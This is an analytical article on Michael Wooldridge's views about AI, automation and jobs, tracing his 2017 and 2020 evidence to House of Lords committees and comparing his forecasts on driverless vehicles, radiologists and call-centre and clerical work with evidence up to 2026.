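# Michael Wooldridge on AI, automation and the future of work

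## Who Wooldridge is and what he told Parliament about jobs in 2017

Michael Wooldridge is the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Oxford. He researches multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with how AI systems interact, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng* names him as one of the field's founders. He came to Oxford in 2012 after twelve years as a professor at Liverpool and, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge*, headed the computer science department from 2014 to 2021. His public career also began in 2014. AIhub's *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), a report of one of his talks, traces it to the many, often exaggerated, press stories about AI that no other researcher was answering. According to the University of Oxford, he has since written two popular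 introductions to AI, given the 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures and served as specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Employment is a side subject for Wooldridge, who is not a labour economist, and his statements about it are few and mostly short. Across them, he holds that AI will change most work and end some routine jobs but is unlikely to cause mass redundancy. He also has a separate worry about software that monitors and manages workers. The record starts with the evidence he gave to Parliament in October 2017.

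### Tasks, jobs and the 47% estimate

People arguing about AI and employment often confuse tasks with jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as steering a lorry or drafting a letter. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over one of them without ending the job. If software starts drafting a solicitor's letters, the solicitor has more hours for clients and may become worth more to the firm. If lower prices then bring in more clients, the firm may hire; if they don't, fewer solicitors will do the same amount of work. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, lists both mechanisms, the change in the worker's value and the change in demand, and adds a third factor, the make-up of the job. Jobs with few core tasks, such as a lorry driver's, are far more sensitive to automation than jobs that mix judgement, strategy and dealing with people.

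It is hard to say how many jobs fall on each side. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, from January 2026, estimates that around half of the workers exposed to AI are in roles where it is more likely to raise their productivity than to do their tasks for them. It also warns that nobody has extensively checked such exposure scores against what happens to workers.

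Technological unemployment is the lasting loss of work because machines do what people used to do for pay. Plenty of people have lost jobs to machines and found others, so a temporary loss does not count. Economists call the assumption that an economy holds a fixed amount of work to share out the "lump of labour fallacy". Job losses from AI would therefore amount to technological unemployment only if replacement jobs failed to appear or the people who needed them could not take them.

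The best-known number in the debate came from two other Oxford academics, Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at risk from automation. They restated this a decade later, in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, as the share of jobs that "could be automated in principle", though people often repeated it as a forecast of job losses. They based the estimate on the premise that people would keep an advantage over computers in creativity, complex social interaction, and work in unstructured surroundings such as a private home. The 47% does not account for what the machines cost or whether the law allows their use, which also affect whether an employer would replace anyone.

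### The session of 10 October 2017

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, had set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that June. Wooldridge was one of three witnesses at its first public session. The others were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. The committee's notice of the meeting, UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017), listed the labour market among the likely questions. The witnesses had an hour. One of the eight numbered questions in the House of Lords transcript is about employment. Wooldridge's answer to it is about 160 words long, and more than half of it is about driverless cars.

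Before that question came up, Wooldridge had stated the premise of his forecast. Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, pointed to a claim in Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge said he meant machines that are conscious and self-aware, and that can hold a conversation like the one they were having. He said these were "not in sight", but did not call them impossible. All the real progress of the past decade, he said, had been in narrow AI, meaning systems for one tightly defined task such as recognising faces. For tasks like that, engineers can collect many examples of right and wrong performance, and the program learns from them by repetition.

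Lord Giddens, a sociologist on the committee, said the matter was important for how far AI "will intrude into job markets". Nobody followed this up. One can infer that if AI masters only narrow tasks with plentiful data, it threatens jobs made up mostly of such tasks and changes other jobs without ending them. Wooldridge did not say this in 2017, but it fits the answer he went on to give. One weakness of his definition was that it tied conversation to consciousness. General-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, which handle many kinds of task without being built for each, later held conversations without anyone having to settle whether they were conscious.

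Bostrom came closer to distinguishing tasks from jobs. He said that people who see a robot perform one task tend to assume it can also do everything else a human with that skill could do, and that this may be false. Wooldridge agreed, and then talked about AI as an aid to human intelligence. He thought that within twenty years something like Google Glass, the computerised spectacles that had flopped a few years earlier, would overlay useful information on what the wearer sees.

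Lord Levene then asked whether the government should already be planning for AI's effect on the labour market. Hall, who answered first, said that repetitive jobs that automation could replace would probably go within ten to twenty years. She said the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed over time, as with all big technological revolutions, but that this was no help to people who lost their jobs in the short term, such as truck drivers. She wanted the government to ask which jobs need people and to value those jobs more. She gave care as an example, saying she did not expect robots within ten years to be able to provide the care her mother had needed at 96.

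"I absolutely agree", Wooldridge said, but he gave no separate argument for either half of her forecast. He added that Britain could race to the bottom or to the top, and that he wanted it to nurture start-ups and grow new technology giants, whose wealth and jobs would make up for "these losses, which will come". The phrase "which will come" was his firmest statement about job losses that day. He did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, or give any reason to think that enough new ones would be created to replace them.

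He had given a reason to expect *some* new jobs in his opening answer. He said that AI is a new software technology that lets computers do things they could not do before, and that any such capability means new products and services. His example, from a week earlier, was a product on sale that translated speech automatically. That product could also take work from interpreters. His general argument is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't address who gets the new jobs.

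Bostrom said that automation would affect the labour market over ten years, but that it was not clear it would be "a dominant driver of worker displacement". Offshoring, or Amazon taking trade from shops, might matter more. He therefore recommended general labour market policy over measures aimed at AI. His forecast does not contradict Hall and Wooldridge, because job losses from automation can be certain and still be smaller than losses from other causes, but he disagrees with them about what to do. A shop assistant who loses a job to online retail and a driver who loses one to software need much the same help, and on Bostrom's view the government has no reason to treat them differently.

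### What Wooldridge proposed, and what it offered a driver

Wooldridge's own proposals were about building an industry. He told the peers that Britain needed more people with master's degrees and doctorates in machine learning, not just more programmers. The shortage was so severe, he said, that someone with a new Oxford doctorate in the subject could reasonably expect to be a millionaire within a few years. He wanted the government to protect London's start-ups, whose culture he called "very, very fragile". He also raised Brexit, which none of the others had mentioned. Many of the people at DeepMind, the London AI company, came from abroad, he said, and Berlin and Paris would have welcomed the firm.

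Wooldridge did not favour a general AI law, saying "AI law, I think no." Britain had had data protection law since 1984, and he thought it was robust, though not rigorously applied. He preferred to ask what AI changed in particular areas such as healthcare and insurance, where companies were beginning to see the value of the data that fitness trackers collect. The trade publication FinanceFeeds reported this advice under the headline *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*.

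After Wooldridge answered the question about jobs, Lord Levene concluded that the government should start retraining truck and taxi drivers. Baroness Bakewell asked Hall how she would feel about a lorry driver caring for her mother. Hall replied, "Why not?", and said that all sorts of jobs supporting people need doing. The chairman then moved on to Bostrom. Wooldridge did not comment on retraining drivers then or later in the session.

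His programme would have done little for that driver directly. Few lorry drivers go on to take a doctorate in machine learning, and a start-up that hires only people with doctorates would not employ the rest. The driver might gain indirectly if a richer technology sector paid more tax or its staff spent more money locally, but Wooldridge did not make that argument, and the gains would take years to arrive. Hall's proposal at least included a job that the driver could do, though it did not address pay, the obvious difficulty with care work. For someone out of work next month, Bostrom's general labour market policy is probably the most useful of the three.

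The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence combined these approaches. Its report *AI in the UK* (April 2018) recommended a doctoral funding scheme with costs shared between government and industry, a growth fund for small AI companies and more visas for skilled workers, and advised against AI-specific regulation for the time being. Wooldridge had asked for all of this, but the committee heard many other witnesses, so his influence is impossible to isolate. The peers also called for significant public investment in skills and said that retraining would become a lifelong necessity, which he had not mentioned.

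### The driverless vehicle forecast

Wooldridge gave dates for only one prediction that bears on jobs, the adoption of driverless vehicles. He called himself more bullish than Bostrom, who had said that ten years might be enough to start to see an impact. "The technology is solved", Wooldridge told the committee, and what remained was to roll it out and deal with the social and legal issues. He called driverless vehicles on British motorways within five years "entirely plausible". He said they would be the norm within twenty years, and that within fifty people's grandchildren would laugh at the idea that anyone used to drive.

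The five years ran out in October 2022. Britain had no driverless passenger service then, and operators could not apply for a permit to run one until 15 May 2026, when a scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 opened. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that no operator had completed even the scheme's first stage in London. Uber and the British company Wayve had begun carrying paying passengers in the city on 3 September, but under the older rules for private hire cars, which require a licensed driver in the driver's seat who stays legally responsible for the journey. Uber's head of autonomous mobility said in the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) that approval to run without a driver was "still playing out".

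City taxis test a forecast about motorways only indirectly, and Wooldridge only called it "plausible". Still, five years was a poor basis for planning. Wooldridge can fairly point out that he had named legal issues as an obstacle, and Popa says the reason London's vehicles have drivers is legal rather than technical. But "solved" was too strong a word in 2017. Nine years later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) still recorded evidence of hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres, and the committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads.

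Those American results come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. By mid-2026 it was providing around 500,000 paid journeys a week, according to TaxiPoint, with more than 3,000 vehicles in ten US cities. Its weekly trips had grown tenfold in two years, and by some estimates it accounted for one in four ride-hailing journeys in San Francisco. Several Chinese cities have driverless services too. Given that growth, Wooldridge's twenty-year forecast, which runs to 2037, could still prove correct. Local Transport Today's *Driverless cars won't be on the road until the 2030s* (2018) reported a more pessimistic forecast from the London Assembly four months after Wooldridge spoke. As of October 2026 that forecast still held for London, but it may fail before Wooldridge's does, because operators were hoping to launch there before the end of the year.

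The peers cared about the effect on drivers' jobs, which is almost untested in Britain. The London trial covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), and every car carries a driver. Software drives the car, but the job survives because the licence requires a responsible person at the wheel. That protection lasts only until an operator gets a driverless permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. London has about 120,000 private hire drivers, and TaxiPoint reported in June 2026 that a taskforce on AI and jobs set up by the Mayor was considering the risk to them. Drivers told the London Assembly Transport Committee that they were desperately worried for their livelihoods, and the committee asked for a fair, funded transition,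 close to what Lord Levene had suggested in 2017.

### Wooldridge's account of the session

Some of the press coverage made Wooldridge sound as if he were promoting AI. AI Business, for instance, described the academic witnesses as "ecstatic" about what AI could do for the British economy. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, published in the winter 2017 issue of the magazine *Inspired Research*, Wooldridge complained that some reports had presented his evidence as "uncritical flag waving for AI". He wrote that he had not intended this and found it hard to see in the transcript. He had aimed to sound enthusiastic but measured about what was likely to be possible, and he invited readers to watch the video and judge for themselves.

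The charge of flag waving is unfair, though the reporters had some grounds for it. When the chairman asked for the biggest opportunities and risks of AI, Wooldridge's first answer covered only opportunities, and late in the session the chairman remarked that he had been "pretty upbeat". But he had also warned about programs that cannot explain their decisions, insurers' use of personal data, and cheap drones that could hunt people in the streets. The article names unemployment, along with privacy and autonomous weapons, as one of his main concerns about AI in the short to medium term. That goes further than his evidence to the committee, in which he gave unemployment half a sentence.

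## The 2020 case that AI will change work more than end it

On 14 October 2020, three years after his first hearing, Wooldridge returned to the House of Lords with a fuller view of AI and jobs. By then he had written a short Ladybird guide to AI (2018) and *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), published in the United States as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes what he thought AI could and could not do. He told the peers that he expected some people to lose jobs because of AI and others to gain them, but he stressed how the work itself would change.

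### The premise in *The Road to Conscious Machines*

In *Can a machine think?*, a review of the book for *Physics World*, Curtis (2020) summarises Wooldridge's account of the state of AI. Computers could do specific tasks very well, such as playing chess or finding anomalies in thousands of X-rays, but they could not understand a story well enough to answer questions about it or interpret what was really happening in a picture. This is close to the distinction between narrow and general AI that Wooldridge drew in 2017, but it is based on abilities that anyone can test, whereas his earlier definition relied on consciousness. The implication for jobs is still that a machine that can check a scan but can't follow a patient's story takes over part of a doctor's work without replacing the doctor.

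That premise is much weaker now, because by 2026 general-purpose AI tools were routinely answering questions about long documents and describing photographs. People therefore have a narrower advantage than Wooldridge had in mind. His conclusion about jobs could still be right, because employers have other reasons to keep people, but it now depends on those reasons.

Mass unemployment is not prominent among the dangers Wooldridge wanted the book to raise. *The road to conscious machines*, a scholarly review by Krzanowski (2021), lists the harms the book covers as killer robots, algorithmic bias, fake AI, mass surveillance and manipulation. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2020) eight days before the hearing, Wooldridge named biased algorithms, fake news and "alienation in labor". The last is the only item about work, and it concerns people who still have jobs,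 since he meant software that monitors and directs an employee's every action.

He also told ACM that he distrusted the popular story about AI because people outside the field hear that a program has beaten every human at Go and conclude that "true" AI must be close. Past hype of that kind, he said, had damaged AI research. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume human-level machines are about to arrive, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of job losses in general, since a machine can replace a clerk without human-level intelligence.

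### The hearing of October 2020

The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the transcript of a session held over Zoom, because of the pandemic, to follow up the 2017 inquiry. Wendy Hall was a witness again, and the third witness was Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist who had just published a book on technology and employment. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original inquiry, repeated a question from 2017 about the biggest opportunities and risks of AI over the coming five years.

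Wooldridge said he stood by his 2017 predictions. He thought the greatest risk was to data and privacy, because current AI techniques need data about people to work with them, which gives companies a standing incentive to collect it. He ranked complacency second, because people see a system making what look like good decisions and start to rely on it, although the technology is "really brittle". He later gave the example of software in Durham that helped to decide whether the police should hold someone in custody overnight.

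Unemployment was not on this list, though he had counted it among his main concerns in his 2017 magazine article. The omission may not mean much, because the question covered only five years, and later in the session he gave a horizon of ten to twenty years for the jobs most at risk. His second risk also has a consequence for employment, though he didn't mention it. If a system is too brittle to trust alone, somebody has to check its work, so a careful employer has to keep some people who know how, though a careless one may dismiss them all until something goes wrong.

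His claim to stand by every prediction was slightly overstated. In 2017 he had told the peers that the technology for driverless vehicles was solved, but in the ACM interview he said that cars with no steering wheel were still some way off. He explained that engineers could not anticipate the many rare situations that a human driver handles with common sense, and that the cars would have to share the road with unpredictable people. He now expected driverless vehicles to start in ports, factories and military sites, and perhaps on fixed taxi routes. If so, drivers who move containers around a port would be the first to lose work, well before the long-distance lorry drivers the peers had worried about.

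### What he meant by a change in the nature of work

Lord Hollick recalled that witnesses to the original inquiry had put between 10% and 50% of jobs at risk. Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% is near the top of that range. None of the three witnesses defended a figure. When Hollick asked whether the country was in the slow lane or the fast lane of disruption, Wooldridge replied that he was probably closer to Hall's position than to Susskind's. He accepted that AI would both destroy and create jobs but preferred to emphasise that it would "change the nature of work". His main example was radiologists, whom he expected to keep their jobs and use AI as a tool.

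The other example came from his own job, a huge part of which was pressing buttons on endless web forms to send them to the next person in a long chain. He said AI would make this smoother and would become embedded in everything people do. It would not "necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant", he said, but some would lose their jobs, particularly in simple form-processing and scripted call-centre work.

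The web forms show how the same automation can have opposite effects on two people. Forms are a minor nuisance for a professor, whose main work is research, teaching and supervision, so software that handles them frees up an afternoon. The next person in the chain may do little except process forms. If so, the software removes most of their job, and whether they stay depends on whether the university has other work for them. Wooldridge described both effects within a minute or two of each other but did not connect them.

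His forecast is hard to prove wrong, because he put no number on "huge" and the word "necessarily" allows for a bad outcome. But it does contradict the confident claim that better AI leads directly to mass redundancy. That was useful for a committee to hear after being given estimates as high as 50%.

The 2020 case also treats changed work and lost work as more separate than they are. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) follows two clerical occupations that, forty years ago, looked likely to disappear. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, rule-bound work that a computer can do. Their wages have since risen by 39%, as the job became more specialised, and their numbers have fallen by 32%. Anyone who interviewed the remaining clerks would hear that computers had changed their work, mostly for the better, even though about a third of the jobs had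 gone.

### The disagreement with Susskind

Susskind told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the pandemic had made automation more of a threat, for two reasons. The first was that firms tend to automate in recessions. He said that about 88% of the losses of middle-skilled jobs in the United States had happened within a year of a recession, although he warned that the pattern was weaker elsewhere. The second was that the virus had given employers a new motive to automate, since machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate. For the time being, the British government was holding automation back by paying up to 80% of the wages of as many as 9.4 million workers.

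Wooldridge worried most about low-paid workers. Many of their jobs had been hard to automate because they involve dealing with people face to face or working with the hands. The Los Angeles Review of Books explains that the skills needed to serve a customer are hard to write down as rules, and that many basic manual tasks are hard for machines, a finding known as Moravec's paradox. In 2020 these features of the work became a liability because the virus spreads through close contact, while office workers could work from home on a laptop.

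Hall agreed that factory workers faced a big risk but doubted that automation would happen quickly. She said jobs had disappeared more slowly than forecasters expected, and some companies were "not even digital, let alone using AI". She thought the pandemic had accelerated automation but also slowed it down, because it had left many firms without the money to automate.

Wooldridge offered little evidence for siding with her on jobs beyond the example of the radiologists, and he had already told the peers to assume that he agreed with everything she said. His view did get some support from his remark earlier in the session that moving AI from the laboratory to doctors is "a long and slow process if you do it right".

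The two Oxford men were closer than the exchange suggests. Susskind told the committee that there would be no "big technological bang" in the next few years. He was concerned that, over the century, more and more people would gradually become unable to make the economic contribution they had expected to make. Wooldridge was talking about the next ten to twenty years, so they could both turn out to be right. Their real difference was over pay. Susskind feared a shortage of *well-paid* work, and Wooldridge said nothing about what the changed jobs would pay.

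Five years later, Susskind had moved towards Wooldridge's wording but was still worried. In his Gresham College lecture *Automation Anxiety*, Susskind (2025) said there were few signs that AI was dramatically affecting the number of jobs, and that unemployment was at record lows in many places. He thought there were signs, however, that AI was affecting the nature of jobs. If his 2020 evidence is read as predicting that the pandemic would quickly bring mass automation, this counts against that prediction, though he had spoken then of a rising threat and given no date.

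But Susskind had a much darker view of what a change in the nature of work could mean. His model was the Industrial Revolution, in which the Luddites, the workers who smashed textile machinery, were wrong to expect lasting mass unemployment but right about nearly everything else. Pay suffered even as productivity rose, skilled crafts such as hand weaving became low-skilled work, and a few owners gained enormous power. Knowing that AI will change work is not enough to predict whether jobs will get better, as the radiologist's does in Wooldridge's example, or worse, as the weaver's did in Susskind's. Wooldridge's examples in 2020 came mostly from professions whose members have a lot of control over how they use a new tool.

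### Slow adoption, and what it can and cannot prevent

Hall was still making her argument in April 2026, when she told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry that AI "is not moving as quickly as they tell us, even on jobs". By "they" she meant the AI companies, which in her view exaggerate because they need customers. She did not develop the point because the panel ran out of time before anyone returned to jobs. A company's motive for exaggerating is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. AI can also advance quickly while firms adopt it slowly, and only the slow adoption supports what she said in 2020.

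Chicago Booth's article *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* supports her view on take-up. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, it predicts that obstacles to adoption and inertia will slow change outside a few sectors such as software. It does not estimate how fast those sectors will change.

The obstacles may also be shrinking. Hall said in 2020 that managers found the technology hard to introduce. In 2026 she appeared before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Lawrence said that anyone in the room could now create software by talking to a machine, and that local council staff had formed AI clubs to work out how to use it. Hall answered that people still have to check such software at every step. Checking takes time and keeps somebody employed, but it is a smaller barrier than having no digital systems.

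Jobs can disappear even where adoption is slow. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini alarmed financial markets with a scenario in which most white-collar employment ends by 2028. A Chicago Booth article cites slow adoption to argue against this scenario, using the example of telephone operators. Automatic exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but human operators kept working in the United States long afterwards. This is a fair objection to Citrini's date, but it doesn't show that the jobs will survive, because machines did eventually replace the operators.

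The speed at which an occupation shrinks affects who is harmed. If people work for about forty years and an occupation has an even spread of ages, roughly 2.5% of its members retire each year. An occupation that shrinks more slowly than that can avoid dismissing anybody by not replacing everyone who leaves. The fall in accounting clerks, spread evenly over forty years, comes to about 1% a year. Had it happened in five years, it would have been over 7% a year, and many clerks would have been looking for new work in middle age. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, from Issues in Science and Technology, the economist David Autor explains that people rarely move from one skilled occupation to another within a career, because the new one demands years of education. He says those who lose a skilled job can usually find work, but it is unlikely to pay as well.

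Counting redundancies, Wooldridge's measure in 2020, misses the jobs that disappear when a firm stops replacing people who leave. Nobody is made redundant, but other people never get those jobs. *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites The Economist's observation that employment in rich countries is near an all-time high, but notes a slowdown in hiring for recent graduates, especially in software development. If AI is the main cause of that slowdown, which is uncertain, counting redundancies would miss most of the damage.

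Slow adoption also holds back the new jobs, as Hall acknowledged to the House of Lords Liaison Committee. She expected office workers to find work auditing AI systems and checking data for bias, but said those jobs were "not there yet" and that Britain was training people for work that did not exist. Adoption slow enough to protect call-centre workers may also delay the jobs they are supposed to move into.

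### What each witness asked for

Near the end of the hearing, Baroness Rock asked each witness to name the one thing the government could do. Susskind asked it to take seriously the prospect of a world without enough well-paid work. One of the best-known responses is a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The pandemic had just made large state payments to people without work look ordinary, but nobody proposed a basic income, and Wooldridge gave no opinion on it. His forecast gives only a weak case for one. If most people keep their jobs in altered form, most of the money would go to people who are still earning, and helping only those who lose their jobs would cost far less. The case is stronger if Susskind is right about the long run, because retraining is of little use when there is not enough decent work to retrain for.

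Hall wanted a stronger Office for Artificial Intelligence and a government that listened to its AI Council, an advisory body she sat on. She told MPs that by April 2026 the council no longer existed.

Wooldridge asked the government to stick to its current policy. Britain was trying to fundamentally change its AI training and capacity, he said, and this was "not a one-year or 18-month project". In 2017 he had called for more capacity, which new centres for doctoral training had since begun to supply. His request follows from his view that the country lacked specialists, but it fits less well with his view that AI will be embedded in everyone's job. If it is, most of the people who need training are office staff and call-centre workers who will never take a doctorate. Earlier in the session, Hall had come closer to addressing their needs when she praised a publicly funded master's course in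 AI for people without a technical background and called for the whole workforce to improve its skills.

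## The jobs he named in 2020, and what has happened to them

Six years after the October 2020 hearing, there is good evidence about radiologists, whose jobs Wooldridge thought were safe. There is some evidence about scripted call-centre work and less about form-processing, the two kinds of work he thought were at risk.

### Radiologists

Wooldridge chose radiology because of a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Wooldridge asked the House of Lords Liaison Committee how many radiologists had lost their jobs to AI since then. "I predict none," he said. This was a guess, but he reasoned that dealing with patients is a big part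 of the job and that AI would free radiologists to concentrate on whatever needs human judgement.

The guess has held up well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay rose by 9% to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Individual radiologists may still have lost jobs to AI.

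Britain is similar, though with less money. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every department in the National Health Service (NHS), counts the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, 4.3% more than a year earlier. The number of complex scans in England grew by 9%. The College, a professional body, estimates that the country is short of 2,313 consultants, or 32% of what it needs. This is not a count of vacancies, and 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, so many hospitals that were short of radiologists were not allowed to hire any. Young doctors have not taken Hinton's advice either. Competition for a training place rose from about four to one in 2013 to eleven to one in 2025.

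Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton could make the prediction with authority, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans doctors order.

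Wooldridge was right that radiologists do much besides reading scans, but he probably overstated the part that patients play. The College found that British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, 16% in meetings with other specialists about patients' care and 10% advising the doctors who request scans. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites an older study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, and says that they talk to patients only occasionally. Radiologists who carry out procedures guided by scans are an exception. About 10% of British consultants work mainly for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, so Wooldridge's argument applies little to them.

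His point about judgement is also weaker than it was. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and comparing possible diagnoses. Deciding which test to order next is the sort of judgement that Wooldridge expected people to keep. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The simulation did not show whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, and it did not compare the system with radiologists reading scans.

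He did not mention the law, which may do more to protect radiologists' jobs than either of the factors he named. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York's public hospitals as saying that "a great deal of radiologists" could already be replaced with AI. The article disputes this, but if he is even partly right, some of these jobs survive because of rules that a government could change.

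Gans thinks radiology's survival should make people more confident about their own jobs, since radiologists were at such obvious risk. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiologists are a special case, because their customers cannot legally hire anyone else. The second argument seems stronger when applied to the workers Wooldridge was worried about, since nobody needs a licence to process a form or read out a script.

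### When faster reading would mean fewer radiologists

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on demand. Suppose that reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's hours and that AI halves the time it takes. Each case then needs 20% fewer hours, or 0.8 of what it needed before. The hospital can manage with fewer radiologists only if the number of cases grows by less than 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The result changes a good deal with the share of time spent reading:

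| Share of hours spent reading images | Hours saved per case if AI halves reading time | Growth in cases that keeps staffing level |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 22% |
| 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 48% | 24% | 32% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

The number of complex scans in Britain has grown by an average of 5.9% a year since 2020. At that rate, demand would grow by the required 25% in about four years. For a teleradiologist who only reads scans, demand would have to double, which would take about twelve years.

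The existing shortage also helps protect jobs. If the College's estimate of need is right, a saving of 20% would leave Britain nearly 900 consultants short even if demand stopped growing. A hospital under financial pressure might still use the saving to cut spending, though it would probably start with the reading it outsources to private companies, which cost the NHS £241 million in 2025. In the United States, the shortage is leading hospitals to buy AI to handle more scans rather than to replace the people who read them, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

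AI is nowhere near halving the time radiologists spend reading scans in British hospitals. About 58% of departments use it to help interpret images, but only 13% of those say it has reduced their workload, and 15% say it has added to it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each finding it flags is real. Wooldridge had hoped that AI would take the drudgery out of paperwork, but radiology departments use it least for that. Only 11% had tools that draft reports, though 24% of the departments using them reported less work.

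He also told the peers that AI would "make better radiologists". It can, but it doesn't do so automatically. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. The software was primitive by today's standards, but the mistake is the complacency that Wooldridge had warned about earlier in the hearing.

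### Decisions made from a form

To explain which jobs were at risk, Wooldridge used a rule from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In Wooldridge's version, AI can make any decision that a person can make in one second. Ng had been slightly more cautious in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, writing that AI could *probably* automate such tasks then or in the near future.

The rule suited the narrow AI of the time. If a person can decide something in a second, the answer probably depends on what is in front of them and not on a long chain of reasoning. Clerical work often meets this condition, and an office that has handled the same form for years also has an archive of completed forms and decisions from which a program can learn. Wooldridge's example was a worker who looks at someone's name, date of birth, salary and address and makes a simple decision. He said software could easily do this,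 though he was not suggesting that it should.

The rule is now far too narrow a guide to what AI can do. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ng never said that slower tasks were safe from automation, but a student who used his rule to choose a career would have avoided data entry and might well have chosen programming.

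Carl-Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the paper behind the 47% estimate, gave a better guide in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in July 2026. He said AI had so far had little effect on the labour market, except in pockets such as translation and coding, where the tasks are mostly "verifiable". Code can be tested, so an AI agent can try something, see it fail and try again. In most other work, Frey said, people still have to check the output. Some form-based decisions are therefore harder to automate than Ng's rule implies. A clerk may take a second to approve a loan, but the bank may not find out for years whether the clerk was right.

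Other parts of Frey's evidence are less comforting for clerks. He said that firms often automate by simplifying a procedure, so a job is not necessarily safe just because a machine can do only 75% of it. The other 25% may be unnecessary. If Wooldridge's university abolished half the steps in its chain of web forms, the people who handled them would lose that work even if no machine could do it.

Frey also pointed out that if AI makes accounting much easier, a firm may hire accountants in Manila instead of the City of London. The London accountant would then lose the job to a person using an AI tool. Wooldridge's forecast does not cover this, because he considered only whether a machine could do the work, not who else could do it with a machine's help.

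### Scripted calls

Wooldridge was "not at all optimistic" about call-centre jobs that need human intelligence only to understand what the caller is saying. Workers follow a script for the rest, so once software can understand speech, there is little left for a person to do. He expected this to take ten to twenty years, putting it between 2030 and 2040.

Some losses have come sooner. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who put the trade unions' case to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant, partly because customers were using AI chatbots to help themselves. He said the remaining workers were getting the most difficult calls, from angry customers or about problems that nobody could easily solve, and that the company refused to discuss whether their pay would reflect this. This is a union-side account of one employer, but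 it fits Wooldridge's reasoning closely, since the routine calls went first. It also fits his more general claim that AI changes the nature of work, though here the work became more demanding and apparently no better paid, which is not the change he described for radiologists.

Other companies have found that they cut too many jobs. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after it introduced a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised. By contrast, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support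 staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so it has a reason to present the change as a success, but its cut is much larger than the reversals.

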